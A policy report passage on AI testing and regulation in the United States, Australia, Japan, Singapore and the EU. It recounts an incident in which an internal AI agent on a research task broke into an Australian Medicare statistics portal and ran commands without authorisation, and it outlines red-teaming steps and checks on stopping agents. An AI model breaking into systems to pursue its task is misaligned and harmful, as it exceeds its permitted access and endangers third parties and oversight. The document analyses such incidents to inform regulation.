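After revising the text, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. INCITS/AI must propose it as a project, and the international committee must accept it. Members can then change it through the normal consensus process. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), NIST promised that it would have no more influence than a typical contributor. The 2026 draft says that NIST expects to "contribute heavily" but will be one voice among many. The word "shall"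 in the document marks what a company must do before it can truthfully claim to conform, and does not create a legal duty.

The second zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It was still an outline on NIST's project page. NIST plans a general framework without specific test methods, in which organisations would start with their objectives, turn them into requirements and then choose suitable methods.

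NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST did not label a zero draft, takes a similar approach in four stages. An organisation sets its objectives, designs the assessment, carries it out and interprets the results. Corporate Compliance Insights warned companies against treating the framework as a test to pass, because a good score on the wrong assessment would create false confidence.

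### Agents and federal purchasing

The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Agents from different companies need common ways to exchange information, and a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know who authorised it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* proposes industry-led standards and open protocols. NIST's role includes holding technical meetings and identifying gaps. The initiative's stated aims include both security and "cementing U.S. dominance". It began with consultations. A request for information on securing agents closed on 9 March, and comments on a paper about agents' identity were due by 2 April.

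The centre's methods can influence purchasing decisions most directly through its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The agreement, announced in March 2026, supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI tools for tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. According to MeriTalk, the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on testing. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests before agencies use AI systems. If GSA asks every supplier for the same test details, companies will have a commercial reason to record them even while AI 800-2 remains voluntary.

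### How quickly the guidance ages

Benchmarks can lose their value within months as models improve or train on the questions, while NIST can take years to finish a document. AI 800-1 still has no final version more than two years after its first draft. The centre tested three new Chinese models in the eight months after comments on AI 800-2 closed. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets, raised the problems of leaked questions and benchmarks that have become too easy in its comments on the TEVV outline, and argued for repeated evaluation.

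NIST responds to this objection in AI 800-2 itself. The Princeton comment quotes its acknowledgement that "the science of AI measurement is rapidly developing" and its promise of updates. The centre does not plan to publish the comments it received, so it is hard to know how many others raised the objection. A revision schedule would make the promise more convincing, but the objection applies more to individual benchmarks than to the guidance. Even when every current benchmark is obsolete, readers will still need to know how many attempts a model had. The greater danger is that the guidance covers the wrong kind of test, for instance if single-answer benchmarks become less informative than long agent tasks.

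NIST is also trying to keep test questions useful for longer by hiding them. In July 2026 it launched AITE, a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In October Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

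Scale withholds the data, which also makes errors in the questions or answer key harder for outsiders to find. The Princeton researchers found such errors in a public customer-service benchmark, where some agents had lost marks for correct answers.

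## Australia: from an advisory institute to proposed legal duties

Australia has no frontier AI developer of its own, and its AI safety institute is among the newest. But on 10 November 2026, its government proposed a legal duty on frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. The British and American institutes cannot count on such a duty. The proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, although ministers had promised AI legislation before they knew about the incident.

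### A small institute with foreign partners

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and opened it in early 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. InvestorDaily's *Government launches national institute to oversee AI safety* adds that it would issue guidance and act as a central hub for the government's work. Sources usually put its funding at A$29.9 million. At two Australian dollars to the pound, that is less than a quarter of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives a year.

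In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney, Charlton named Kate Conroy as the institute's leader and Paul Salmon as its head of safety science research. Other staff had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. He said the institute had started testing frontier models with "technical partners" in its first month, but did not name the partners or the models. He gave no headcount and mentioned no agreement with an AI company.

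Charlton described two research projects. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are studying what happens when many AI agents interact. One agent may pass a malicious instruction or a mistake to the next, so harm can spread even if every company's agent works as intended. In the other, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is studying how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems at scale. The institute and British partners support that work, and Charlton expected results by the end of the year.

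In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said the agreements gave the Australian institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. He did not list access to models among the benefits. A British method for testing models' cyber skills would save the Australian institute months of work, but it would still need access to a model to test.

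### What Australia can test for itself

An institute in this position needs no one's permission to test open-weight models as thoroughly as its computing budget allows, or to pay for the public version of a closed model and examine how it behaves in Australian conditions. For example, if a hospital wanted an assistant to explain Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the institute could check the answers against Australian rules, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do on Australia's behalf.

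For other tests, the Australian institute needs help from a developer or a foreign government. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a "helpful only" version, and only the developer knows what its agents did during training. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed that even the British institute, with a larger budget and three years of contacts, can miss out on a new model. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, reports that an Australian parliamentary committee found evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access, even when the supplier is in a closely allied country.

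Australia does have some things to offer in return. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* argues that domestic researchers and computing infrastructure would make the country a stronger partner when it seeks access to advanced models. The government also wants companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would bring "access and influence". OpenAI is already involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney.

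### Ninety-two days from breach to briefing

The weakness of relying on what developers choose to share became clear in September 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small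 test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
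| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the intrusion only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It sent the warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

The government was responsible for the last nine days. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for its minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. On 19 September an adviser texted the agency's security chief to ask whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. He replied that nobody had, because his team had concentrated on confirming the flaw, fixing it and looking for further damage. Those were sensible priorities for a cyber incident, but the institute could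 have helped investigate why an agent with a research task had attacked a server and whether it might do so again.

The incident also shows the limits of testing released models. The agent was internal, so the Australian institute could have tested every public OpenAI model without encountering it.

### The review and its 18 recommendations

The government set up a taskforce and commissioned a Rapid Review from several agencies, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not published the full review, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind the recommendations.

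Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) picks out three proposals. The agencies want the government to consider compulsory safety reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour (when a system pursues something its developers did not intend) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. They also suggest exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to the criminal law to deal with serious misconduct.

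Near misses matter because the agent tried and failed to attack the health institute before it succeeded at Services Australia. If OpenAI had been watching for such attempts and reacted at once, it might have stopped the run before the second attack.

One option for the criminal law is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without having to show that anyone there meant the agent to break in. The police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun investigating OpenAI.

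Several of the recommendations are only to "consider" or "explore" an option, so the government can accept them without committing to adopt that option. For example, it could study the new offence, decide against it and still have followed the recommendation.

In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, a parliamentary committee working on the same problem recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory incident reporting. He also said OpenAI now had extra monitoring so that staff could stop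 training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't.

The government later described its plans as aligned with the committee's advice. However, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. If ministers influenced the advice, its agreement with their plans is weaker evidence of independent support.

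### From existing regulators to new standards

In 2024 the government had already issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and consulted on mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings (Australian Government, 2024). At the AI Safety Forum, Charlton still expected existing regulators to do most of the work, each in its own field. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* gives the example of the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which oversees AI in medical device software. Charlton stressed that the institute worked closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

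*AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in July 2026. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, with legislation expected in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the plan also covered the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian artists and writers. The government was already planning legislation when it learned of the Medicare breach two months later, but the breach gave ministers a concrete reason to include safety duties for frontier companies.

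Charlton outlined how such duties might work in another Sydney speech on 8 October. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the speech in *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). In his view, voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, while detailed technical rules go out of date with each generation of models. He proposed that the state set a standard for a company's safety process, and that the company identify, test, report and manage the risks of its own systems. He compared this with the regulation of workplace safety, banks, critical infrastructure and parts of aviation.

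Take a company that trains AI agents with access to the internet. A detailed rule might require a particular network filter, which could be useless against next year's agents. Under a process standard, the company would have to work through the problem itself:

1. It identifies the risk that an agent will break into somebody else's server.
2. It tests whether its controls hold when an agent tries to get past them.
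3. It decides what will trigger an alarm and who can stop the run.
4. It records the tests, alarms and decisions so that a regulator can examine them.

The regulator could act against a company that skipped the second step, even if no agent had escaped. The records would also help show whether the company had taken reasonable steps, which would matter if parliament created the "failure to prevent" offence.

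As with a safety case, the weakness of this approach is that the company chooses which risks to examine and how hard to test for them. The company's process can also be too slow, as when OpenAI's review found the Medicare intrusion only weeks after it happened. A standard that only required companies to review their training runs would not have shortened that delay. The standard would also have to set a deadline for the review, and someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether the review was adequate.

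### Six proposed duties

The government set out its plan on 10 November in a release called *New Australian AI safety and security protections*. The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The table lists the duties as Piper Alderman reports them and compares each with the Medicare case.

| Proposed duty | How it relates to the Medicare incident |
|---|---|
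| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | The agent was internal, so rules for released products alone would not have covered it |
| Identify and manage serious risks from the company's models | The company would have to plan for agents that attack outside websites |
| Allow independent evaluation | Evaluators with enough access could test the controls on internal agents |
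| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | OpenAI took 83 days, at least 29 of them after it had recorded the breach |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Outsiders could compare the company's plan with what it did |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Lessons from one incident could become requirements for every company |

The first and fourth duties fit the incident best, and they depend on each other. If the reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, only better monitoring, not the duty to notify, could have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the breach. Australian guidance on securing test environments covers the technical side of that problem.

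A reporting duty also works only if a competent body receives the reports. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 20 June, it would have gone to the same inbox, and the institute might still have waited nine days. The law or its supporting rules would have to name a body that receives reports at any hour and passes them to the people who need them.

### A regulator to punish and an institute to test

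A new regulator would enforce the duties with what the government calls "significant penalties". Piper Alderman says the institute would supply technical expertise and oversight as global standards develop. Information Age is more specific, reporting that officials said the institute itself would carry out the independent assessments of models. Mayger (2026) notes in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the regulator will be part of the AI bills the government is already writing.

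Companies can currently ignore an Australian test result. Under the proposed law, if the institute does the testing, its results could become evidence in a penalty case, although the institute itself would gain no power to fine anyone. It would therefore need written protocols and complete test records before it assessed its first model.

Separating the two bodies could help testers stay on good terms with developers, as in the British MPs' plan, but the effect will be small if the testers have to pass everything to the regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the MPs' proposed regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing, whereas none of the six Australian duties would let the regulator stop a training run.

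The parliamentary committee's final report, which Piper Alderman summarised on 2 December, goes further than the government on access by recommending embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. These evaluators might have seen the June intrusion in OpenAI's records, which outside testers of a finished model could not have seen. The committee also wants more money for the institute.

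The committee suggests that companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. The British institute could test a model in London, for example, and Australia could accept the result. This would spare the company a second test and let a small institute use the work of a larger one. But companies give the British institute access voluntarily, so Australia would be basing a legal duty on an arrangement that a company can decline. Australia would need the full test record as well as the score.

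Staffing is another concern. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the people who would do this work, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the answer, but a duty to allow evaluation achieves little without enough qualified evaluators.

### What the government has not decided

The announcement included no draft legislation or start date. Ministers expected to give more detail by the end of 2026 and to introduce the bill in 2027. The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law either.

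Nobody yet knows which companies the duties would cover. The government described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge", which is too vague for a legal test. Piper Alderman lists computing power, capability and revenue as possible measures. Computing power is easy to apply before any testing, but the British institute accepts that it can miss risky systems. Capability is closer to the risk but requires testing the model first. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger, since an unreleased agent like the one in the Medicare case earns nothing.

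Ministers also have to define "serious risk", "rapidly" and a reportable "incident". They have not set the size of the penalties or decided whether directors could be personally liable. Nor have they decided how extensive independent evaluation should be or how to protect trade secrets during it.

Another undecided point is whether the government could use a company's own report to punish it. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities may use certain information that a company discloses voluntarily. The committee wants to extend them to mandatory reports. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

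In the Medicare case, such a rule would have stopped a regulator from using OpenAI's email to fine the company, but the regulator could still have used Services Australia's server logs. Companies would have less reason to hide an incident. But if the victim had kept no logs, the company's report might be the only evidence, and a regulator that knew what had happened might be unable to penalise the company. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not include them in its six duties.

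### The arguments for and against legal duties

The case for legislation starts from Charlton's point about competition. A company that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to cut tests short. A testing duty that applies to both companies would remove some of that disadvantage. Reporting creates a similar problem, because a company that discloses an embarrassing incident may look less safe than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's support for compulsory reporting suggests that at least this duty would not be opposed by the whole industry.

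Ministers also argue that rules would help the industry by increasing public trust. Albanese called social licence, meaning the public's acceptance of an industry, "absolutely critical" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Their argument is plausible given the local backlash against AI companies over data centres and copyright, but it is an untested political forecast.

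In their 2024 *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds accepted that AI policy should protect cyber security, national security and democratic institutions, but insisted that it must not infringe on the opportunities AI offers. They were writing before the current proposal and did not estimate the cost of losing those opportunities.

Compliance costs matter more in a small market. If compliance cost A$10 million a year, a developer that earns A$100 million in annual profit from Australia would probably pay, but one that earns A$5 million might withdraw. Australians would then lose access to its models, and the remaining companies would face less competition. Requiring a separate Australian test for every model would increase this risk. The government could reduce it by accepting tests and documents that companies already prepare elsewhere, for instance to meet their duties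 under the EU's AI Act.

It is also unclear how Australia would enforce the duties against foreign developers. A company with Australian customers and a data centre in Sydney could lose business if it didn't comply, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model from abroad may have no business in Australia, and its model would remain available for download whatever the regulator decided.

These objections are strongest against the duty to allow evaluation, which is expensive and depends on access to models and staff overseas. They are much weaker against incident reporting. Telling a government that an agent has broken into a government server costs a company little, and Australia needs that information even if its market is small.

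## Japan and Singapore: test guides for companies that build on AI models

Japan and Singapore wrote their main test guides for companies that build on AI models they didn't train. Most companies that use AI never train a model. A bank or an airport usually pays for access to somebody else's model, or downloads an open-weight one, and adds its own instructions, documents and filters. The guides are voluntary, whereas South Korea has put AI duties into law.

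### Who does what in the two countries

Japan's institute, AISI Japan, belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. In an August 2025 presentation, AISI Japan (2025) described its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI. It studies evaluation methods and standards for the government and acts as a national hub that collects work from industry and universities.

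It is unclear whether AISI Japan now tests unreleased frontier models. Another presentation, from January 2025, lists surveys, work on evaluation methods, plans for a testbed and cooperation with institutes abroad, but no such tests (AISI Japan (2025)). The institute's practice may have changed since.

Singapore's institute is at the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre. Much of the country's guidance for companies comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and also promotes the digital industry. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops test software and brings companies together to try it. Both countries' institutes also take part in joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them.

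### What an application adds to a model

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) breaks a typical application into five parts. An input filter screens the user's message. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, such as which topics to avoid. A knowledge base supplies the company's own documents. The model writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

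Any of these parts can fail. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents and passes relevant extracts to the model. If last year's price list is still among the documents, even a model with excellent test scores may quote outdated prices. Companies can also weaken a model's safeguards by training it further for their own purposes.

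IMDA therefore recommends two kinds of test. In output testing, the tester uses the finished application as a customer would and judges the answers. In component testing, the tester examines the application's parts, which can reveal faults even when the answers are correct. For example, an application might answer one question correctly even though its search found irrelevant documents, and then fail on the next question.

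A company can test a component by switching it off. Suppose a chatbot gives 2 harmful answers to 200 hostile prompts with its output filter on, and 60 with the filter off. The company then knows that the model's own refusals would not be enough if the filter broke.

Testing an application does not show what the underlying model could do elsewhere. Another company's product may use the same model without a filter, and an attacker may give it better tools. The British institute uses "helpful only" versions of models to study what they could do in such cases. A bank mainly needs to know what its own customers will encounter.

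### Japan's twelve perspectives

AISI Japan published the first version of its Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in September 2024. The current version, 1.20, is AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), published in Japanese on 7 July 2026. The guide is for managers who build or supply AI systems and for the executives responsible for them. The table pairs each perspective with a shortened version of one of its suggested checks.

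| Perspective | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Does the system refuse to give information useful for crime or weapons? |
| False information and manipulation | Do answers match the documents the system retrieved? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does the answer stay the same when only a person's sex or nationality changes? |
| High-risk or unintended use | Does the system avoid causing harm when people use it for another purpose? |
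| Privacy | Could someone identify a person by combining several answers? |
| Security | Do defences against malicious text still work when the text is inside an image? |
| Explainability | Does the system show the sources of its answers? |
| Robustness | Does the same question get a consistent answer each time? |
| Data quality | Are the data accurate, and can the company trace their origin? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and descriptions of the system, model and data exist? |
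| Autonomous behaviour (agents) | Can staff notice that an agent has drifted from its goal, and stop it? |
| Interaction with the outside world (agents) | Can the agent use only the tools it needs? |

The last two are new. To prepare them, AISI Japan collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, according to the summary it published with the guide. It concluded that preventive measures, such as limiting an agent's permissions, would not stop every problem, so companies should also be able to observe what an agent is doing and control it when something goes wrong. Evaluators should trigger a fault in a realistic test environment and see whether a person can stop the agent, rather than rely on a design document that mentions a stop button.

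Some agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a company could use this text to find out why an agent misbehaved. AISI Japan acknowledges a safety argument against storing the text. As a compromise, it suggests encrypting the text and decrypting it only after an incident.

The company that trains a model is responsible for testing the data and the model, and the company that builds it into a product is responsible for testing the whole system. Both should repeat their tests, including while people are using the product. AISI Japan expects companies to do most of this testing themselves, but recommends bringing in people who did not work on the system, from inside or outside the company, for a more independent view.

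The guide's main weakness is that it gives no pass marks. For harmful output, evaluators measure a toxicity score and decide whether there is "a problem" with it, so two companies could get the same score and reach opposite conclusions. The guide is also inconsistent about agents that work with other agents. Its summary includes a robustness check for them, but the main text describes the risk without giving a check.

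### Fifteen steps for attacking your own system

A second document, AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), covers deliberate attacks. Its 15 steps fall into three stages.

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planning | 1. Decide to start. 2. Find the budget, staff and any outside testers. 3. Plan the exercise. 4. Prepare the test environment. 5. Confirm whom to alert if something goes wrong. |
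| Attack | 6. Develop risk scenarios. 7. Turn them into attack scenarios. 8. Carry out the attacks. 9. Keep records. 10. Close the attack phase. |
| Reporting | 11. Analyse the results. 12. Draft a report and have stakeholders review it. 13. Report the final results. 14. Plan and make improvements. 15. Follow up. |

The red team needs experts on AI systems and people who plan and carry out attacks. The manager responsible for the system also takes part. In step 8, the team first tries individual prompts, then uses what it learns to design attacks on the whole system.

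AISI Japan tried the method on a RAG system before publishing this version of its guide in March 2025. It explained how it carried out each step and released the resulting documents as examples (AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024)). Companies new to red teaming can see what finished documents look like if their staff read Japanese.

Readers of the July 2026 evaluation guide who want details of attacks on agents have to consult the red-teaming guide, which is more than a year older and concentrates on systems that answer questions.

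### Singapore's checklist, pilot and Starter Kit

Singapore introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a toolkit for testing traditional AI systems against principles such as safety and fairness, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*. The AI Verify Testing Framework is now a checklist of company processes grouped under 11 principles. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, but a company with a new chatbot also needs to know which tests to run.

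To find out, IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The applications included a bank's internal chatbot, an assistant for money-laundering investigations and a tool that summarised medical reports.

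In one of these tests, the firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, with software that wrote a hostile prompt, scored the chatbot's reply and rewrote the prompt to make the next attempt more effective. The software tested for six kinds of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation and help with illegal activities. An automated attacker can try far more variations than a person can, but it needs another AI model to judge the replies.

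Judging answers was one of the hard parts of testing. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, reports that human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing tests to interpreting results. IMDA explains that AI judges can give inconsistent marks and may prefer longer answers, and recommends that experts check a sample of those marks. Good test data are also hard to find. A company may have to generate artificial examples from a small set of real ones, and the artificial examples may miss unusual customer questions.

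The pilot led to the Starter Kit, whose first full version appeared in January 2026 after more than 60 companies had commented on it. Version 1.0 covers five risks, one more than an earlier draft: incorrect answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A company first decides which of these risks matter for its application and sets a pass mark for each. It then runs the tests and compares the results with those marks. IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

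As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. A small company can run that many, but tests of this size miss rare failures. If a chatbot passes all 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate still extends to about 7%. If it passes all 200, the interval extends to about 1.8%. IMDA recommends adding red teaming where rare failures would be serious.

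Companies can run some of the tests in Project Moonshot, the foundation's free software. The software grades the application from A to E, and the company can download a report or the detailed data (AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*). The grade is convenient for managers but could mislead them, because an A does not mean the application has met the pass mark the company chose.

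### A bank's chatbot under both guides

A bank might want to put a chatbot on its website to explain fees, tell logged-in customers their balance and block lost cards. It would pay an outside developer for the model.

Under the Starter Kit, the bank would first rate the risks. Anyone can visit the website, so data leaks and hostile prompts matter more than they would for an internal tool. Wrong answers about fees could cost customers money. Biased decisions would be a minor concern unless the chatbot also recommended loans. The bank might then require correct answers to 95% of fee questions and no leaks in 200 attempts.

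Following the Japanese guides, the chatbot's manager would go through the perspectives, gather the documents that describe the system, and organise a red team. Because the chatbot can block cards, the manager would probably treat it as an agent and add the checks on autonomous behaviour and outside systems.

| Issue | Japan's guides | Singapore's Starter Kit |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee | Compare the answer with the retrieved documents | Score answers for accuracy, then test the document search separately |
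| A customer asks for medical advice | Check that the chatbot refuses or gives a harmless answer | Check that it responds suitably and makes nothing up |
| A stranger asks for a customer's balance | Test for leaks; check access rights, logs and whether staff can step in | Measure what leaks, how often and how easily; check for excessive refusals |
| The chatbot blocks the wrong card | Check its permissions, its record of actions and whether staff can stop it | Largely outside version 1.0, which covers text tasks |
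| Pass mark | None given | The bank sets one before testing |
| Records | Descriptions of the system, model and data; logs; a red-team report | A test report or data file, if the bank uses Moonshot |

The difference over refusals could change which chatbot the bank chooses. Suppose it tests two versions with 100 attempts to steal data and 100 honest questions from customers about their own accounts. Version A leaks nothing but refuses 40 of the honest questions. Version B leaks once and refuses 2. Version A does better on the Japanese privacy checks, which would not show that it refuses too many honest questions to be useful. Singapore's additional check would show this, and the bank would see that neither version is ready.

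Japan's guides are more useful for the chatbot's card-blocking function. If a customer complains that the chatbot blocked the wrong card, the bank needs a record of what the customer wrote, which command the chatbot sent and whether anyone could have intervened. A high score for text answers would not help the bank find the cause.

A red-team exercise would also show why the bank cannot rely on tests of the model alone. In step 6, the team identifies customer records as the information to protect. It then gets the model to request another customer's balance, but the bank's database rejects the request because the login covers only one account. The application therefore protects the records even though the model failed. AISI Japan would still want the bank to fix the weakness, because an attacker could use a harmless-looking flaw as a step towards a more damaging attack.

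The guides are compatible, so the bank could use both. It could take pass marks and a check for excessive refusals from Singapore's guide, and agent checks and red-team paperwork from Japan's. Much of the testing would overlap, since AISI Japan drew on Singaporean publications in writing its guide.

### Many ordinary firms or a few extreme risks

AISI Japan and IMDA both want companies to adopt AI as well as test it. In October 2025 AISI Japan set up a task force of companies to improve its evaluation tools. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026) describes two outcomes the task force wants to avoid: unsafe AI that harms users and society, and safe AI that is so inconvenient or expensive that nobody wants it. Companies that sell AI have an interest in keeping tests cheap, but the concern is reasonable, because a small company will probably skip a test that costs more than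 its whole chatbot.

Guides for ordinary companies can also reveal problems that frontier testing misses. In late 2024 IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries test models in their own languages. The experts found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday use. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, often in answers about women and caregiving. An evaluator in London who tests cyber-attacks in English would not find this bias, which affects far more people than a 32-step intrusion does.

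However, neither guide gives a company a way to measure the most dangerous abilities of the model it has bought. Both cover requests for help with weapons, but the company tests a finished product with its safeguards on. Few banks have the specialists to find out what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

It is also hard to tell how widely companies use the guides. The pilot involved more than 30 companies, and its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has been running since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Those figures show interest among volunteers, who were probably already more careful than average, but not how many companies changed a product or delayed a launch because of a test.

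These guides are more practical for ordinary companies than the British institute's methods, which require access and expertise those companies don't have. But they still depend on someone else to test the underlying model in more depth. IMDA tells companies to consider the developer's own safety tests when judging how likely a risk is. A bank in Singapore can check whether its chatbot leaks account details, but it has to rely on the developer or a government institute to find out whether the same model could help someone break into the bank.

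## The European Union and South Korea: tests and documents required by law

The European AI Office is a regulator and represents the EU in the Network, the international group of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul statement. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and also places safety duties on developers of very large models, although the government is holding back most fines. Australia is still drafting comparable duties.

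### A regulator with a small testing team

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The two counts may refer to different dates or teams. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has at least twice as many technical staff on either count.

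The AI Office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser who supports model testing. The office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. Even so, the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

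General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and other companies often build products on them. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the most advanced ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. These risks include weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". If they are not enough, it can:

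- request documents and information
- demand access to a model and evaluate it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine the developer

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A company that turns over €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one that turns over €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, or 3%.

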